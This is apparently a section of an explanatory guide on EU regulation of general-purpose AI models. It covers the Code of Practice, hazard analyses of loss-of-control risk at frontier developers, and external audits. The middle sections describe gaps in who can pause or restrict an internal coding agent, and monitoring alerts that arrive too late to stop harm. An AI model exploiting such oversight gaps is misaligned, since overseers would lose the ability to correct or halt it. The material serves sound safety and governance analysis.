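Makers of general-purpose models have no harmonised standard to follow. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, records that the Commission had not yet requested one. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU’s wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air*, reported that the Commission wanted to test its Code of Practice first, which could leave companies without legal certainty until at least 2030. Waiting is defensible because a standard takes years to write and the models change within months. But the delay also burdens providers further down the chain, who have no agreed form for requesting evidence.

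Independent experts wrote the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. The Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes the Code as an adequate voluntary tool for showing compliance. The listed signatories include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, but not Meta. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show in another way that it meets the transparency and copyright duties.

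The transparency chapter is the most useful part for the refund agent's provider. Signatories keep a standard documentation form up to date. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, they give it to companies building on the model within 14 days of a request unless they have a legitimate reason for delay. They retain it for at least ten years. A provider can test the arrangement by requesting the form before signing a contract.

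The safety chapter covers only models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The experts who led the drafting assumed that the chapter would apply to 5 to 15 companies, but warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years. The *Safety & Security Chapter*, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, commits each signatory to adopting a framework that sets out which risks it considers acceptable and why, carrying out a full risk assessment before release, and reporting to the AI Office.

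Following the Code gives no presumption of conformity. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the authorities have to disprove the conformity of a company that follows a cited standard, whereas a signatory to the Code must still show that it complies, though the Code gives it an accepted way to do so. The Code also covers models rather than the products built on them. Under its safety chapter, signatories should consider foreseeable software around the model, but they cannot know about faults in a particular product, such as a shop's agent that refunds the wrong customers.

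### Hazard analysis of frontier models

Some researchers have applied hazard analysis to the companies that make frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models. Their main concern is loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) examines an agent that writes code inside such a company. It counts control as lost once staff can no longer restrict, check, undo or halt the agent's changes in time to prevent serious harm.

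No company gave the study access to its internal records, so the study pieced together a typical developer from published safety frameworks, laws and research. It then applied the methods STECA, STPA and FRAM. STECA looks for gaps in a system's intended design, such as a decision with no named person to make it. FRAM traces how ordinary variation in people's work can add up to a hazard.

The first method produced about 50 gaps. The published material described monitoring and access controls fairly fully, but was much thinner on who governs them:

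- No source named who can pause or restrict the agent, who assesses catastrophic risk, or who reports incidents.
- Four safeguards, including the list of permitted commands, had someone to enforce the rules but nobody named to write and review them.
- One named role could widen the agent's use, but no named role could narrow it.

Using STPA, the researchers identified eight hazards, including safeguards that no longer match the model's actual abilities. They also found that a correct intervention can come too late. In their scenario, the monitoring alert came 30 minutes after the action. The refund agent can pay 60 refunds of €100 in that time, so a shop with the same delay could lose €6,000 before anyone knew. Using FRAM, the researchers also found that routine shortcuts can gradually weaken safeguards and make them less independent of one another.

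Carlucci and colleagues checked the requirements from the first method against research on operations, whistleblowers' accounts and investigations, and marked each as supported, violated or unknown. The check cannot distinguish a missing control from an undisclosed one, and they do not claim that the controls are absent in practice. They also accept that other analysts would probably draw a different control diagram and find different hazards. The results are therefore better used as a list of questions for a developer than as findings about any company. The refund agent's provider can ask itself the same questions, starting with who may lower the transaction limits at night.

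*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) gives analysts a more general set of prompts, which list ways an AI system could cause each part of a control loop to fail. The paper demonstrates them on an invented intelligence agency whose AI agents monitor chat messages. The framework so far covers only a simple control loop in operation. It leaves out groups of agents and systems that change their own training, which are among the cases that worry people most.

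### Outside audits of model developers

In late 2026, outsiders examine frontier developers in two main ways under EU law. Signatories to the Code engage independent evaluators before release, and the Commission can carry out its own evaluations. Neither leads to a certificate, because the AI Act does not provide for certification of general-purpose models.

The Code requires evaluators to have relevant expertise and protect confidential information, but not to be accredited. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists two exemptions, one for makers that have already shown their model is as safe as a comparable one and one for makers that cannot find suitable evaluators after reasonable efforts. Evaluators may get access to the model's internal activations, its written reasoning and a version with the fewest safety measures, so that they can see the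 full extent of what the model can do.

The Commission's powers are newer. Rules in force since 10 August 2026 set out how it selects independent experts, obtains access to a model and runs proceedings that may end in a fine (reproduced in Future of Life Institute, *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, 2026). The access can extend to source code (European Commission). CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the AI Office relies mainly on technical discussions with companies for now and expects to use its formal powers when those discussions fall short.

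There is a good case for turning this work into certification. A developer can quote only the reassuring parts of an evaluator's report, and buyers cannot easily compare reports from different evaluators. A certification scheme would fix the scope and the model version, separate the certification decision from the testing, and give someone the power to withdraw the result. It would also save effort, since thousands of providers may build on the same model and few of them could examine it themselves. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed a step toward certification with four "AI Assurance Levels", which range from time-limited audits to continuous checks that should remain reliable even if the developer tries to deceive the auditor.

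The case against certification is stronger at present. Certification requires specified criteria, but under the Code each developer writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, so two developers could both pass while accepting very different dangers. A test may also find no dangerous ability because the evaluators had too little time or skill, and a new version of the model can make the result obsolete.

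Independence is a further problem. When the research organisation METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the report before publication. That was a reasonable condition for access to confidential information, but a certifier could not accept it, because the company under assessment would control what the public learned.

For now, it makes more sense to treat an outside evaluation as a check on specific claims about a specific version. Some of those claims are ready for stricter checks, because an auditor can establish whether a developer followed its own framework, or protects its weights as it claims, without any agreement on how much risk is acceptable. The refund agent's provider can put an outside evaluation report in its technical file, but it still has to test the agent itself, because evaluators who test whether a model helps with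 biological weapons or cyberattacks have no reason to check whether a shop's agent refunds the right customer.
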